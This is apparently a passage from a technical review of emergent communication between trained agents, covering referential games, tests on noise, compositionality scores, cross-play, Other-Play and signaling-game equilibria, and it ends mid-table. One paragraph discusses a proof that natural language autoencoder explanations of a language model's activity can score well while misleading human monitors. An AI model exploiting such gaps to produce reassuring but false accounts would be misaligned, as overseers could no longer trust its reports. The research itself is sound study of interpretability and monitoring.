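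The swap test is weaker evidence than 99% suggests. A sender that simply named the target vector would also change its symbol whenever the two vectors had different names. With K names used equally often, that happens in 1 − 1/K of pairs, which is 50% for two names but 98% for 58, the most symbols any sender used in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments. A clearer test would keep the target and replace the other vector. A sender that names the target should then keep its symbol, while one that compares the two vectors would often change it.

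Success on noise doesn't rule out concepts either. Two people can agree on which of two clouds looks more like a rabbit, and two networks with similar rabbit detectors could do the same with noise. The agents also scored 72% and 83% on different photographs, so their codes carried over to some extent from one beaver to another. The researchers' conclusion that the agents had extracted no concept-level information is therefore too strong.

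A later experiment confirms that agents can stay close to their input and still communicate about noise. Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, trained agents on photographs with a more recent visual network, using 15 random seeds. They found the same drift and the same above-chance success on noise. They then added a penalty to the training objective,

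(1 − RSA of sender and receiver) + (1 − RSA of sender and input) + (1 − RSA of receiver and input),

where RSA is the similarity score described above. The penalty stopped the drift without making the agents worse at the game, but they still beat chance on noise. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the penalty made the two agents' representations of noise more alike, raising the score between them from 0.43 to 0.54.

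The penalty also didn't help with pairs of pictures that differ in who does what, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. Agents did about as well on these as on noise. Preserving the similarities in the input evidently isn't enough to make agents describe a scene.

### What the visual system contributes

If a visual network has already learned to group pictures of dogs together, symbols that go with dogs may reflect that earlier training more than anything the agents worked out between them. Mihai and Hare (2021) tested this in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, using Havrylov and Titov's game, in which the receiver has to find the target among 127 other pictures. The pictures were small photographs from ten classes, such as cars and birds, and messages had up to five symbols. They compared a visual network pretrained on labelled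 photographs with one that kept its random starting weights and one that learned only from the game.

Mihai and Hare were concerned that agents could win by hashing, which means computing a short fingerprint from a picture's raw data. A fingerprint identifies a picture without describing what it shows. To detect hashing, they looked at how the receiver ranked all 128 pictures after reading a message. If the message describes a car, other pictures of cars should also rank high.

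On average, about 14 of the 128 pictures belong to the target's class. If a receiver recognised the target by its fingerprint and ranked the rest at random, pictures of that class would have an average rank of about 60, and about 1.4 of the top five would belong to it. This second figure is 1.4 rather than the 1.0 that Mihai and Hare give because one in ten of the remaining pictures would be of the right class by chance. If a receiver put the target first and the rest of its class next, the average rank would be 7.35 and all of the top five would belong to the class.

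| Visual network and training | Success | Target's class in top five | Average rank of target's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on labels | 0.90 | 1.86 | 46.3 |
| Random weights | 0.93 | 1.69 | 51.7 |
| Learned from the game | 0.94 | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| Pretrained, varied views | 0.48 | 2.14 | 38.1 |
| Learned, varied views | 0.72 | 2.00 | 42.4 |
| Learned, rotation task | 0.72 | 2.05 | 42.9 |
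| Learned, rotation task and varied views | 0.53 | 2.22 | 37.2 |

Agents whose visual network learned only from the game had the highest success rate and came close to pure fingerprinting. In the rows with varied views, the researchers cropped and recoloured the pictures separately for each agent, so the sender and receiver no longer saw identical images. In the rows with a rotation task, the sender also had to work out how far the researchers had rotated its picture, which is easier for a network that recognises the object. Both changes made the messages carry more information about the class but lowered the success rate.

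Even the best result is well below what a receiver that groups pictures by class would achieve. The messages also contained much more than the class. The receiver placed the target in its top five 92% of the time, compared with 36% for a message giving only the class. Mihai and Hare say they can't tell whether the rest of the message describes meaningful features, such as colour, or is just a more robust way to identify individual pictures. They measured object classes and did not report a test on pure noise.

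Visual networks can also steer agents towards one feature over another. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, used 64 kinds of object that differed in colour, size and shape. They trained some visual networks to treat objects of the same colour as similar, and others to do this for size or for shape. On average, the messages removed 87% of the uncertainty about the feature the network favoured and 47% about the others. All these groups of agents won more than 91% of their games, so their scores alone would not have shown that they were talking mostly about different features.

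Their agents' visual networks still represented the objects after learning from the game. An ordinary network that started with a strong bias towards colour came to represent all three features better. Unlike the agents in Bouchacourt and Baroni's same-image game, these agents usually saw different pictures of the same object. Their visual networks also kept training on object classification throughout, which neither of Bouchacourt and Baroni's games required.

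### Learning to see from scratch

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni trained agents without pretrained vision on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The sender could send one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures. In some runs, both agents saw the same version of each photograph. In others, each agent saw a version that was cropped, recoloured and blurred differently.

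They also repeated the noise test, this time using images made of random pixels. The table shows how often the agents won. Guessing would win 0.8% of the time.

| Views in training | Visual networks | New photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared by both agents | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Varied | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Varied | Shared by both agents | 82.2% | 0.8% |

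Agents with identical views won about ten points more often on photographs than agents with varied views, but largely by relying on low-level details that noise also has. Varied views completely removed the ability to use these details. A message only helps if it describes something both agents can see. Any property of the pixels works when their views are identical, but if the picture's colours and edges differ between views, the agents need properties that survive those changes, as the shape of a bird does better than the brightness of the picture's top left corner.

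However, a score at chance on noise doesn't prove that agents have learned concepts. Dessì and colleagues also trained the sender design that Bouchacourt and Baroni had used, with 127 distractors instead of one. These agents won only 31.2% of games with photographs and 0.8% with noise, which is about chance, even when the sender and receiver had identical views. A visual network may turn all random-pixel images into nearly the same list of numbers, which would leave the agents nothing to distinguish. Bouchacourt and Baroni's random vectors remained different from each other.

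The researchers therefore also compared symbols with the photographs' categories. For agents with varied views and separate networks, normalised mutual information was 0.58. This measure is mutual information divided by the average entropy of symbols and categories, so it runs from 0 to 1. But a sender that picked symbols at random would score about 0.51. With about 50,000 test photographs and 2,048 symbols used equally often, each symbol would cover only about 24 photographs, few enough to look informative by accident. Dessì and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test that their score was above chance, but it was only about 0.07 above this baseline.

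The pictures behind each symbol are better evidence. Photographs that shared a symbol tended to come from related categories, with an average similarity of 0.18 on a scale based on a dictionary's tree of concepts, compared with 0.08 for agents with identical views. Some of the most common symbols went with birds on branches, dogs indoors, or objects that glow in the dark. These themes are recognisable, though few match an English word. The symbols also helped the agents win 72% of games with photographs from 80 categories they had never seen.

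### A forger in the game

Varied views work because the researchers choose which changes to make. Bernard and colleagues asked whether the choice of pictures, or an opponent, could have the same effect. Their pictures showed computer-generated objects that varied in shape, size, colour and position, and the receiver chose between a target and one distractor. To measure abstractness, they offered the receiver the sender's picture and another of the same kind, and doubled the probability that it picked the other one. The result is 1 if the message doesn't help the receiver tell the two pictures apart, and near 0 if it identifies the sender's picture.

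| Target and distractor in training | Abstractness | Success when the target is another picture of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Another picture of the kind; distractor of a different kind | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Sender's own picture; distractor of a different kind | 0.853 | 0.992 |
| Sender's own picture; any distractor | 0.511 | 0.771 |
| Sender's own picture; any distractor; forger | 0.594 | 0.768 |

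The second row surprised the researchers. Both agents saw the same target picture, so describing its background shade would have been enough to win. They did describe individual pictures at first, but over 1,000 rounds of training they gradually shifted to describing kinds. In the same-image game of Bouchacourt and Baroni, the receiver also chose between the sender's own target picture and one of a different kind, but the agents did not learn kinds. Their sender saw both pictures and could compare them, whereas the sender here saw only the target. The two studies also differ in their pictures, visual networks and length of training, so we can't say which of these differences explains the different results.

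The forger is a third network that reads the message and draws a picture intended to fool the receiver. Bernard and colleagues reasoned that low-level details are easy to forge, so the receiver would learn not to rely on messages about them. The forged pictures often reproduced the right background, and abstractness rose from 0.511 to 0.594, a difference that was probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). The forger therefore discouraged some picture-specific messages, but the messages did not identify kinds any better. They also gave less information about the object's colour, which is part of what defines its kind, and more about its size and position. The experiment did not include a noise test.

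### Messages that describe the scene

Lin and colleagues required each sender to be able to reconstruct the scene from its compressed message, to tie messages to the input. In the game with two doors, they grouped about 4,000 messages by similarity and found one group that went with scenes in which no door was visible and another with scenes in which the red door was open.

This is good evidence that the messages carry information about the doors, but they also carry everything else that helps with the reconstruction. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents report what they see indiscriminately, and that the method may fail when agents need to be selective. The method also does not guarantee a shared vocabulary, because each agent learns its own compression, so two agents can use different symbols for the same thing.

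Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a related limit for a system that writes in English. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a short English text about the internal activity of a language model, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the text. If we swapped "red" and "blue" in every text and had the reconstructing model swap them back first, the reconstruction would be just as good, but a person reading the text would believe something false. A high reconstruction score therefore can't show that the words mean what readers take them to mean.

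Denamganaï also tested what readers could learn from such texts, using about 95 conversations with each of two language models. Readers had to identify which conversation a text was about, and to pick a true account of the conversation from among false ones that differed in one or two claims. The scores run from 0, for a reader given evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100%, for one that always ranks the true account first. For one of the models, readers scored 58 to 74% at identifying the conversation. At picking the true account, a language model acting as reader scored 12% for that model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Even fluent English can therefore help a reader identify a conversation while conveying little of what was said in it.

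### Does a code about pixels mean anything?

Under the rule that compares one number, m0 means that the target is the one with the higher value, and it is false if the sender makes a mistake. It changes the probabilities of the receiver's options, as Skyrms's account requires. Once the agents have settled on the rule, m0 also has functional content, because both gain when the receiver acts on it. A code about properties that people don't notice is therefore still meaningful. Human languages have relational expressions too, such as "the brighter one", and people could describe a patch of television static if they had to.

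Such a code has no names for kinds of things, and this has practical consequences. When Dessì and colleagues cropped and recoloured the test photographs separately for each agent, the success of agents trained on identical views with separate visual networks fell from 91.2% to 1.9%. Their code worked only when both partners saw the same picture. Agents trained on varied views still won 65.6% of their games. The word "dog" works for a dog in shadow or seen from behind, and for a dog that neither speaker has met. By Harnad's standard, this ability to pick out members of a category is what connects a name to the world.

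Bouchacourt and Baroni compare their agents' code to a conceptual pact, the psychologists' term for an agreement two people reach, during a conversation, on how to refer to something. Like a pact, the code is private and it works. But people make pacts out of words that already have meanings, so an eavesdropper can usually guess what they are talking about. Someone observing the agents can see only which symbols go with which pictures, and may well conclude that a symbol means "beaver" when its use follows a rule about the size of a number.

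## Does a symbol keep its meaning across contexts and partners?

The word "red" means much the same in a new sentence, from another speaker, or to a listener who has never met the speaker. Symbols that agents learn through reward often lack this stability, even when they reliably correlate with something in the scene. A symbol's meaning may change between the first and second rounds of a conversation, or depend on which agent emits it. The agents can still win nearly every game because each has learned one partner's habits.

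### One game with three vocabularies

Kottur and colleagues tested stability across contexts with Task and Talk, a game similar to the question-and-answer game of Das and colleagues. It uses the same 64 combinations of colour, shape and style, and the questioner again has two rounds to find out two attributes of an object that only the answerer sees. The questioner's task is an ordered pair of attributes, such as colour and shape, so there are six possible tasks. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise.

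The researchers trained the agents with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. They did this three times, changing the number of symbols and the answerer's memory. All three versions reached 100% on the training objects.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both values right on new objects | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
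| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Guessing would get both values right 6% of the time and at least one right 44% of the time. The test had only 78 questions, one for each combination of 13 held-out objects and six tasks. The percentages in the fourth column match 20, 30 and 58 right answers. The gap between 20 and 30 could be chance, and Kottur and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs. The jump to 58 is much harder to explain by chance.

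With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the object. Answering 14 and then 31 meant the red filled triangle, and so did 40 and then 1. The agents had no agreed code for new objects, so they did badly on those.

### The same symbol in round one and round two

In the version with 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols, the questioner named its whole task in the first round, using X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style, in either order. Its second symbol varied even when the task stayed the same. This version seems designed for a more sensible language, with one question for each attribute and one answer for each value, but the agents didn't develop it.

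The answerer then had to identify one of 16 combinations of values, and it used its two answers jointly to do so. A made-up fragment of such a code, for the task of colour and shape, shows what happens to the symbols:

| First answer | Second answer | What the pair stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | blue triangle |
| 1 | 2 | red circle |
| 2 | 1 | red square |
| 2 | 2 | green triangle |

In the first round, the symbol 1 means "blue triangle or red circle", and in the second it means "blue triangle or red square". Neither meaning is a single colour or shape, and a listener who missed the first answer can't identify the object from the second. If the task is colour and style, the same pair of answers means something else. A questioner that has learned the whole table of meanings still never makes a mistake.

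This lack of composition, which Kottur and colleagues blame for the failures on new objects, can't be the whole explanation. A new object is a new combination of three values, and each task asks about only two of them. Unless the researchers chose the held-out objects specially, almost every pair of values in the test also occurred in training, on an object that differed in the third attribute. The agents had a code for "blue circle", but the answerer often failed to use it when the blue circle came in a style it hadn't had in training.

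To get consistent meanings, the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. An answerer without memory can't tell the second round from the first, so it must treat the same question the same way in both. The questioner now asked for one attribute at a time, with Y for shape, X for colour and Z for style. Shown a red filled square, the answerer replied 2 (square) to Y and 4 (red) to X. During training, success rose from 40% to 80% within about 25 epochs, as most of the symbols acquired their final use. Most of the remaining errors on new objects came from the answerer, which gave a wrong value of the right attribute.

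Even here, the answer 1 means blue after X and triangle after Y, much as "six" can answer a question about someone's age or their shoe size. Its meaning is stable only if we count the question as part of the symbol. The researchers also changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so the experiment doesn't show which restriction mattered more.

### Scores for composition

Reading tables of symbols by eye takes too long when there are many, so researchers use numerical measures. Context independence, described earlier, measures whether each concept has its own symbol. The most common measure of composition is topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, we count the attributes on which they differ and the edits needed to turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between these two lists of distances,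 with a maximum of 1.

Here are two codes for the same four objects:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | a a | a a |
| Blue square | a b | a b |
| Red triangle | b a | b b |
| Red square | b b | b a |

Both codes identify every object. In Code A, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In Code B, the meaning of the second symbol depends on the first, so b means "square" after a and "triangle" after b. Topographic similarity is 1 for Code A and −0.5 for Code B.

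Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, argue that topographic similarity says little about how a code combines its parts. They add a stricter measure, positional disentanglement,

posdis = (1/L) Σ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ),

where the sum runs over the L positions in a message. I(sⱼ; a₁) is the mutual information between the symbol in position j and the attribute it tells most about, I(sⱼ; a₂) is the same for the runner-up, and H(sⱼ) is the entropy of the symbols in that position. Code A scores 1. Code B scores 0.5, because its second symbol, taken alone, tells us nothing about either attribute. A variant of the measure ignores order and looks only at how often each symbol occurs.

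Like context independence, all three measures leave out the receiver and depend on a list of attributes that the researchers supply.

### Understanding new combinations without stable symbols

Researchers look for composition largely because they expect it to help agents handle new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this expectation in a game where the sender describes an input with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the receiver must reconstruct them all. They held out 10% of the inputs and counted only runs that got more than 99.9% of the training inputs right.

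Success on the held-out inputs rose with the number of possible inputs (a rank correlation of 0.86) and was almost perfect when that number was largest. The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed, so the benefit comes from seeing each value alongside many others. The researchers list Kottur and colleagues' experiment among those that need repeating with more varied inputs before anyone concludes that ordinary networks can't generalise.

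Composition mattered much less. At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with success on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. That result is weaker than it sounds because most settings had ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the level used. Better evidence comes from a setting with two attributes of 100 values each, where codes with more than 98% success on new inputs had positional disentanglement ranging from 0.02 to 0.72.

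The researchers took one of these codes apart. Its messages had three symbols, and they gave the trained receiver messages with some of the symbols shuffled:

| What the receiver gets | First attribute right | Second attribute right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first symbol intact | 1% | 3% |
| Only the second symbol intact | 1% | 68% |
| Only the third symbol intact | 89% | 1% |
| Second and third intact, first shuffled | 89% | 69% |

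In a language described by Chaabouni and colleagues, the third symbol mostly names the first attribute and the second symbol mostly names the second attribute. The first symbol is nearly useless alone, but the receiver needs it to get every answer right because it settles cases where one of the other symbols is ambiguous. Its contribution therefore depends on the rest of the message. Chaabouni and colleagues compare this with ambiguous words in human languages, which listeners interpret from the surrounding phrase.

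High positional disentanglement is a better sign than high topographic similarity that agents will generalise to new inputs. Agents' accuracy on new inputs exceeded 80% for 90% of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, but for only 11% of those with topographic similarity above 0.5. These figures pool all settings, including small worlds where agents generalised badly whatever their code, which may explain part of the difference. Still, topographic similarity above 0.5 is poor evidence that the symbols will work in new combinations.

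Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, question what it means for a symbol to have its own meaning. They wrote two codes by hand for pairs of numbers, each with 31 possible values, and trained only the receiver. The first code sends the two numbers. The second sends their difference and their sum, wrapping around when a result falls outside the range. For 5 and 3, the first code sends 5 and 3, and the second sends 2 and 8. The table shows the receiver's accuracy on new pairs.

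| Code | Receiver must report the numbers | Receiver must report the difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Difference and sum | 0.08 | 0.97 |

Each symbol in the second code also has a fixed meaning, although only the first code is compositional by the usual measures. In the second code, a 2 in first place always means that the first number is two more than the second. The code looks tangled only if we treat the two numbers as the basic facts. When the receiver had to report other mixtures of the numbers, it failed on new pairs with both codes.

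Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers might test directly for the abilities they want instead of aiming for composition. Their codes are hand-made, so they show what is possible, not what trained agents tend to do. Composition in terms of attributes that people notice also matters to anyone who wants to read the messages, and Chaabouni and colleagues found the most tangled codes hard to analyse. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) argues the other side, pointing out that the critics' games require receivers to produce quite different things, from the full input to a transformed version of it.

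### Two speakers in one pair

In most referential games, one agent always sends and the other always receives, so nobody can check whether both would use a symbol the same way. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) built a game in which the agents swap roles. One agent gets a fruit and the other gets two tools, each described by a list of properties such as having a pit or a blade. The agents take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool. Both get a reward of 1 if it is the better tool for that fruit. Who gets the fruit and who starts are random, so both agents learn every role.

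The agents clearly communicate. They chose the right tool in 97.4% of games. Agents trained without messages did so in 88.5%, because they had learned that some tools are better on average. The researchers also measured how much each message changed the other agent's next move and message, compared with its average response to randomly drawn symbols. Drawing the symbols at random helps detect the influence of predictable senders, which the causal influence metric can miss. In 78% of games, each agent influenced the other at least once.

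The messages also carried information about the objects. A separate network that read whole conversations identified the fruit correctly 37% of the time, compared with 6% for guesses based on how common each fruit was.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then let an agent play with a copy of itself, which would change nothing if both agents spoke the same language. Success fell to 67%, well below the score of agents without messages, so the copies must have acted on symbols that they misread. To check whether the two codes overlapped at all, the researchers trained a network to identify the objects in conversations where agent A had the fruit and agent B the tools. When they tested it on the same objects with the roles reversed, its accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. Evidently, a symbol that goes with apples when A sends it doesn't when B sends it. The researchers call the two codes idiolects,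 the linguists' term for one person's own way of speaking.

This can happen because the agents are rewarded for understanding each other's messages but never for understanding their own. The pair therefore has two one-way codes, and no training game tests whether they match.

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents did all this with their memories intact. The two researchers object to making agents forget in order to produce language, because they think language shouldn't emerge merely as a substitute for memory. But their game didn't test composition, since each message was a single symbol.

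### Partners from other training runs

Self-play means testing agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play means testing them with partners from separate training runs. For two pairs of agents, 1 and 2, the cross-play score is

XP = ½ · [ J(sender 1, receiver 2) + J(sender 2, receiver 1) ],

where J is the average reward. The difference between the self-play and cross-play scores shows how much of the agents' success depends on habits they share only with their own partner.

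Chauhan and Bera ran this test in their arena with the drone and the ground vehicle. Messages are the only link between the two, so a drop in success must come from the messages. The researchers trained 25 pairs that differed only in their random seeds, then tested every drone with every vehicle from another run, for 600 combinations. Success was 0.980 with the training partner and 0.144 with others. The 600 combinations aren't independent because they come from only 25 runs, but the 95% interval for the second figure is narrow (0.123 to 0.171) even after the researchers accounted for this.

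A vehicle paired with an unfamiliar drone does worse than the scripted vehicle without messages, which scored 0.242. Unfamiliar messages are therefore worse than none, because the vehicle acts on them.

### Does a dictionary help?

Perhaps the pairs use the same code with different labels. If one drone emits 1 for north while another vehicle's code uses 3, a dictionary that turns 1 into 3 would solve the problem. With four symbols, there are only 24 one-to-one dictionaries.

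Chauhan and Bera built a dictionary for each combination of drone and vehicle. The dictionaries recovered 17.3% of the lost success, raising the average from 0.144 to about 0.29. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, 22.6%, about 77% of the gap remains. The 17.3% also overstates how much the codes have in common. Shuffling the data used to build the dictionaries should destroy any real correspondence, but dictionaries built from shuffled data still recovered 8.6% of the gap. Chauhan and Bera think some relabellings help merely by steering messages towards symbols that the vehicle uses more often.

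They also tried a separate dictionary for each of four contexts, because a code could change its labels with the situation and still be perfectly regular. This did slightly worse, recovering 14.7%. However, most games ended before the later contexts arose, so two of the four dictionaries were based on only about nine and two time steps. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether labels change with context.

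A dictionary between two codes can fail if they divide up the world differently. In these runs, the symbols carried about as much information about the goal's sector as about the direction the vehicle had to steer. "Turn left" has no fixed translation into "north", since the correct turn depends on where the vehicle is facing. A decoder that read the sector from single symbols was right 53.5% of the time within the run it came from, compared with 44.5% for always naming the most common sector. In other runs, it was right 27.1% of the time without a dictionary and 41.6% with one.

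### Training against private codes

If agents fail with strangers because they rely on arbitrary habits, training could penalise such habits. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain their method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't confer each pull a lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. But agents from separate runs settle on different levers and match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. Strangers should choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

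Other-Play leads agents to this choice by randomly relabelling the game for each agent's partner during training. The relabellings come from a list of symmetries, which are exchanges of names that leave the game unchanged, such as any reordering of the nine equal levers. The method maximises the expected return J(π₁, φ(π₂)), averaged over all symmetries φ, where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies. A habit that depends on an arbitrary name fails most of the time under this training, so the agents drop it.

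Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player can spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank, and the maximum score is 25. Swapping colours leaves the game unchanged, so they used these swaps as the symmetries. They trained 12 networks with each method, and some networks also had to predict whether their own cards were playable.

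| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they would not have revealed the differences in the last column. In one mismatched pair with ordinary training, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The extra prediction task helped more than Other-Play did alone, perhaps because it makes agents attend to what a hint reveals about the cards.

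The researchers also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two programs. They scored 15.75 on average with the best Other-Play program and 9.15 with a strong program trained by ordinary self-play. When the same deck was used, scores were higher with the Other-Play program in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in 3.

Other-Play removes only the habits that its list of symmetries covers. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't change this rule, so training couldn't remove it.

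Other-Play has a more serious limit for emergent communication. In Lewis's game, swapping m0 and m1 is a symmetry. If we train a sender that follows Protocol A with a receiver whose messages we swap half the time, the pair scores 1 in half the games and 0 in the others, an average of 0.5. The agents would score the same average by ignoring the messages, so Other-Play would give them no reason to use a symbol that starts without meaning. It works in Hanabi because the rules give every hint some content that strangers can rely on.

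*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play (with the partners they trained with), 17.36 in cross-play (with agents from separate training runs) and 12.18 with a program that plays like a person. The paper's own method considerably narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play.

These tests use partners that differ mainly in their random seeds, and partners built by different teams would probably differ more. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated separate teams using Other-Play by varying program details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. They dropped 11 of their 22 versions for playing too badly. Among the rest, partners from the same version averaged 4.89 and partners from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.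 Testing across seeds therefore seems a fair shortcut, at least for one method in one game. They also warn against using few seeds, because cross-play scores tend to fall into separate clusters. In one version, three of the eight runs were much weaker than the rest, and when every run plays every other, a few weak runs affect most of the pairings.

### Populations

Agents can also learn a shared code by training with several partners. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained agents to forage on a five-by-five grid. Two items have different scores, each agent sees only one score, and both agents must pick up the better item at the same moment. They can't see each other, but each sends the other one of four symbols per step. The table shows how often agents succeed with others from their population and with copies of themselves, and how often two agents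 send the same symbol in the same situation.

| Training | Success with others | Success with a copy | Same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, only with each other | 0.987 | 0.065 | 0.215 |
| Two agents, also with copies of themselves | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.598 |
| Three agents, only with each other | 0.977 | 0.944 | 0.527 |

The agents trained as a single pair repeat the result of the fruit-and-tool game in a more extreme form. They succeed 98.7% of the time, yet they emit the same symbol only about as often as two agents choosing at random among four would (0.25). Adding a third agent is enough to change this. If A and B each have their own code, C has to understand both, and A has to understand both B and C, so sharing one code becomes simpler. However, part of the failure with copies may come from identical agents clashing in how they move, rather than from their symbols.

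The researchers then arranged 15 agents in a ring, where each trained only with its two neighbours and, in some runs, with copies of itself. In the runs with copies, agents further apart on the ring used less similar symbols and succeeded less often together, much as dialects differ more with distance. Without copies, an agent's messages could resemble those of an agent it had never trained with more than those of a neighbour.

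Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also report that topographic similarity rose with population size before levelling off, and they take this as a sign of composition. This is modest evidence, because the measure was a poor predictor of success on new combinations in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments. The highest value came from a population of two, and the researchers suspect that those agents had adapted too closely to each other. Populations also do not always converge. The paper cites an earlier study in which larger populations had less similar languages, and suggests that the earlier study's one-way communication and centralised training may explain the difference.

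Agents trained as a population come to share a code, but outsiders don't learn it. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi and found that agents from separately trained populations still coordinated badly. In the lever game, a population can agree on one of the nine equally rewarded levers, and another population will probably agree on a different one.

An outsider can still learn the code, and seems to learn it more easily when it is compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues froze trained senders and trained new receivers to understand them. For receivers with the original design, the code's positional disentanglement, a measure of compositionality, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with performance on new combinations. With a different kind of receiver network, the correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.50. A sender's code may be easy to learn for partners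 built like its original one and noticeably harder for others.

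## Why does reward not settle what a message means?

Two pairs of agents can earn the same reward with different codes, and an agent from one pair can fail when matched with a partner from the other. Better training won't always prevent this, because the reward depends on what the receiver does, and many codes lead the receiver to do the same thing. Some differences between codes are harmless, as when English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien", but others affect what we can say the messages are about.

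### Any symbol will do

Suppose there are n states, n messages and one right act for each state. A perfect protocol gives each state its own message, and there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to do that, all of which earn the full reward. Three states allow 6 perfect protocols, four allow 24, and ten allow 3,628,800.

If the reward depends only on the state and the act, and all symbols are equally easy to use, swapping symbols in both agents' rules leaves the reward unchanged. Random starting weights and a few lucky early rounds then decide which protocol the agents learn. With three states, if all six protocols are equally likely, two separate runs will learn the same one one time in six. A sender from one run paired with a receiver from the other will be right one time in three on average, which is no better than guessing.

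The second premise can fail. Suppose s0 occurs nine times in ten and sending m1 reduces the reward by 0.1. Protocol A uses m1 only for the rare state, so its average reward is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Protocol B uses m1 for the common state and averages 0.91. Reward therefore favours Protocol A, much as it would favour short words for common things. But if the two states are equally common, both protocols average 0.95.

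Lewis would not have seen relabelling as a threat to meaning. He was modelling convention, and a convention has to be one of several arrangements that would have worked. Within a pair that follows Protocol A, m0 has a definite use. The choice of label matters only to outsiders who want to read the messages or join in, and a dictionary would let them do both if the two codes drew the same distinctions.

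### Different groupings, same score

Reward doesn't always force two codes to draw the same distinctions. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) contains a proof about referential games in which the sender sees only the target. With one distractor, a sender is optimal exactly when it makes

Σ P(m)²

as small as possible, where P(m) is the share of games in which it emits m. This sum is the probability that the target and the distractor call for the same message, which leaves the receiver guessing. It depends only on how often the sender uses each message, and not on which objects share one. Any sender that uses its messages equally often is therefore optimal with a suitable receiver.

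Suppose the objects are cards numbered 1 to 4 and the sender has two messages. The table shows three ways of grouping the cards. In the discrimination game, the receiver must pick the target from two cards drawn at random. In the estimation game, it must guess the target's number and loses the square of its error.

| Cards that share a message | Success in discrimination | Average squared error in estimation |
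|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 75% | 1.25 |

In the discrimination game, the messages could equally well mean "low" and "high", "odd" and "even", or "outer" and "inner". These are different groupings of the numbers, so relabeling the messages cannot turn one into another. In the estimation game, only the first grouping is optimal, because confusing 1 with 2 is penalized less than confusing 1 with 4. A reward that gives credit for near misses can therefore determine a meaning that a discrimination reward leaves open.

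The proof assumes that the receiver can learn any rule. Real networks learn some rules more easily than others, and would probably learn "low" and "high" before "outer" and "inner". In that case the network's design determines the grouping, as it did when Ohmer and colleagues' visual networks biased messages towards colour or shape.

### Stuck at two thirds

All the protocols so far were optimal, but agents can also settle on a bad one. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's messages don't depend on the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither agent can gain by changing alone, because the messages contain nothing the receiver could use, and informative messages wouldn't change what the receiver does. With three equally likely states, babbling earns an average reward of 1/3.

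Pooling is harder to notice because the agents still communicate to some extent. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, analyse a game with three states, three messages and three acts. In the pooling case, the sender sends m1 in both s1 and s2, and either m2 or m3 in s3. The receiver answers m1 sometimes with a1 and sometimes with a2, and always answers m2 and m3 with a3.

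| State | Message | Act | Chance of being right |
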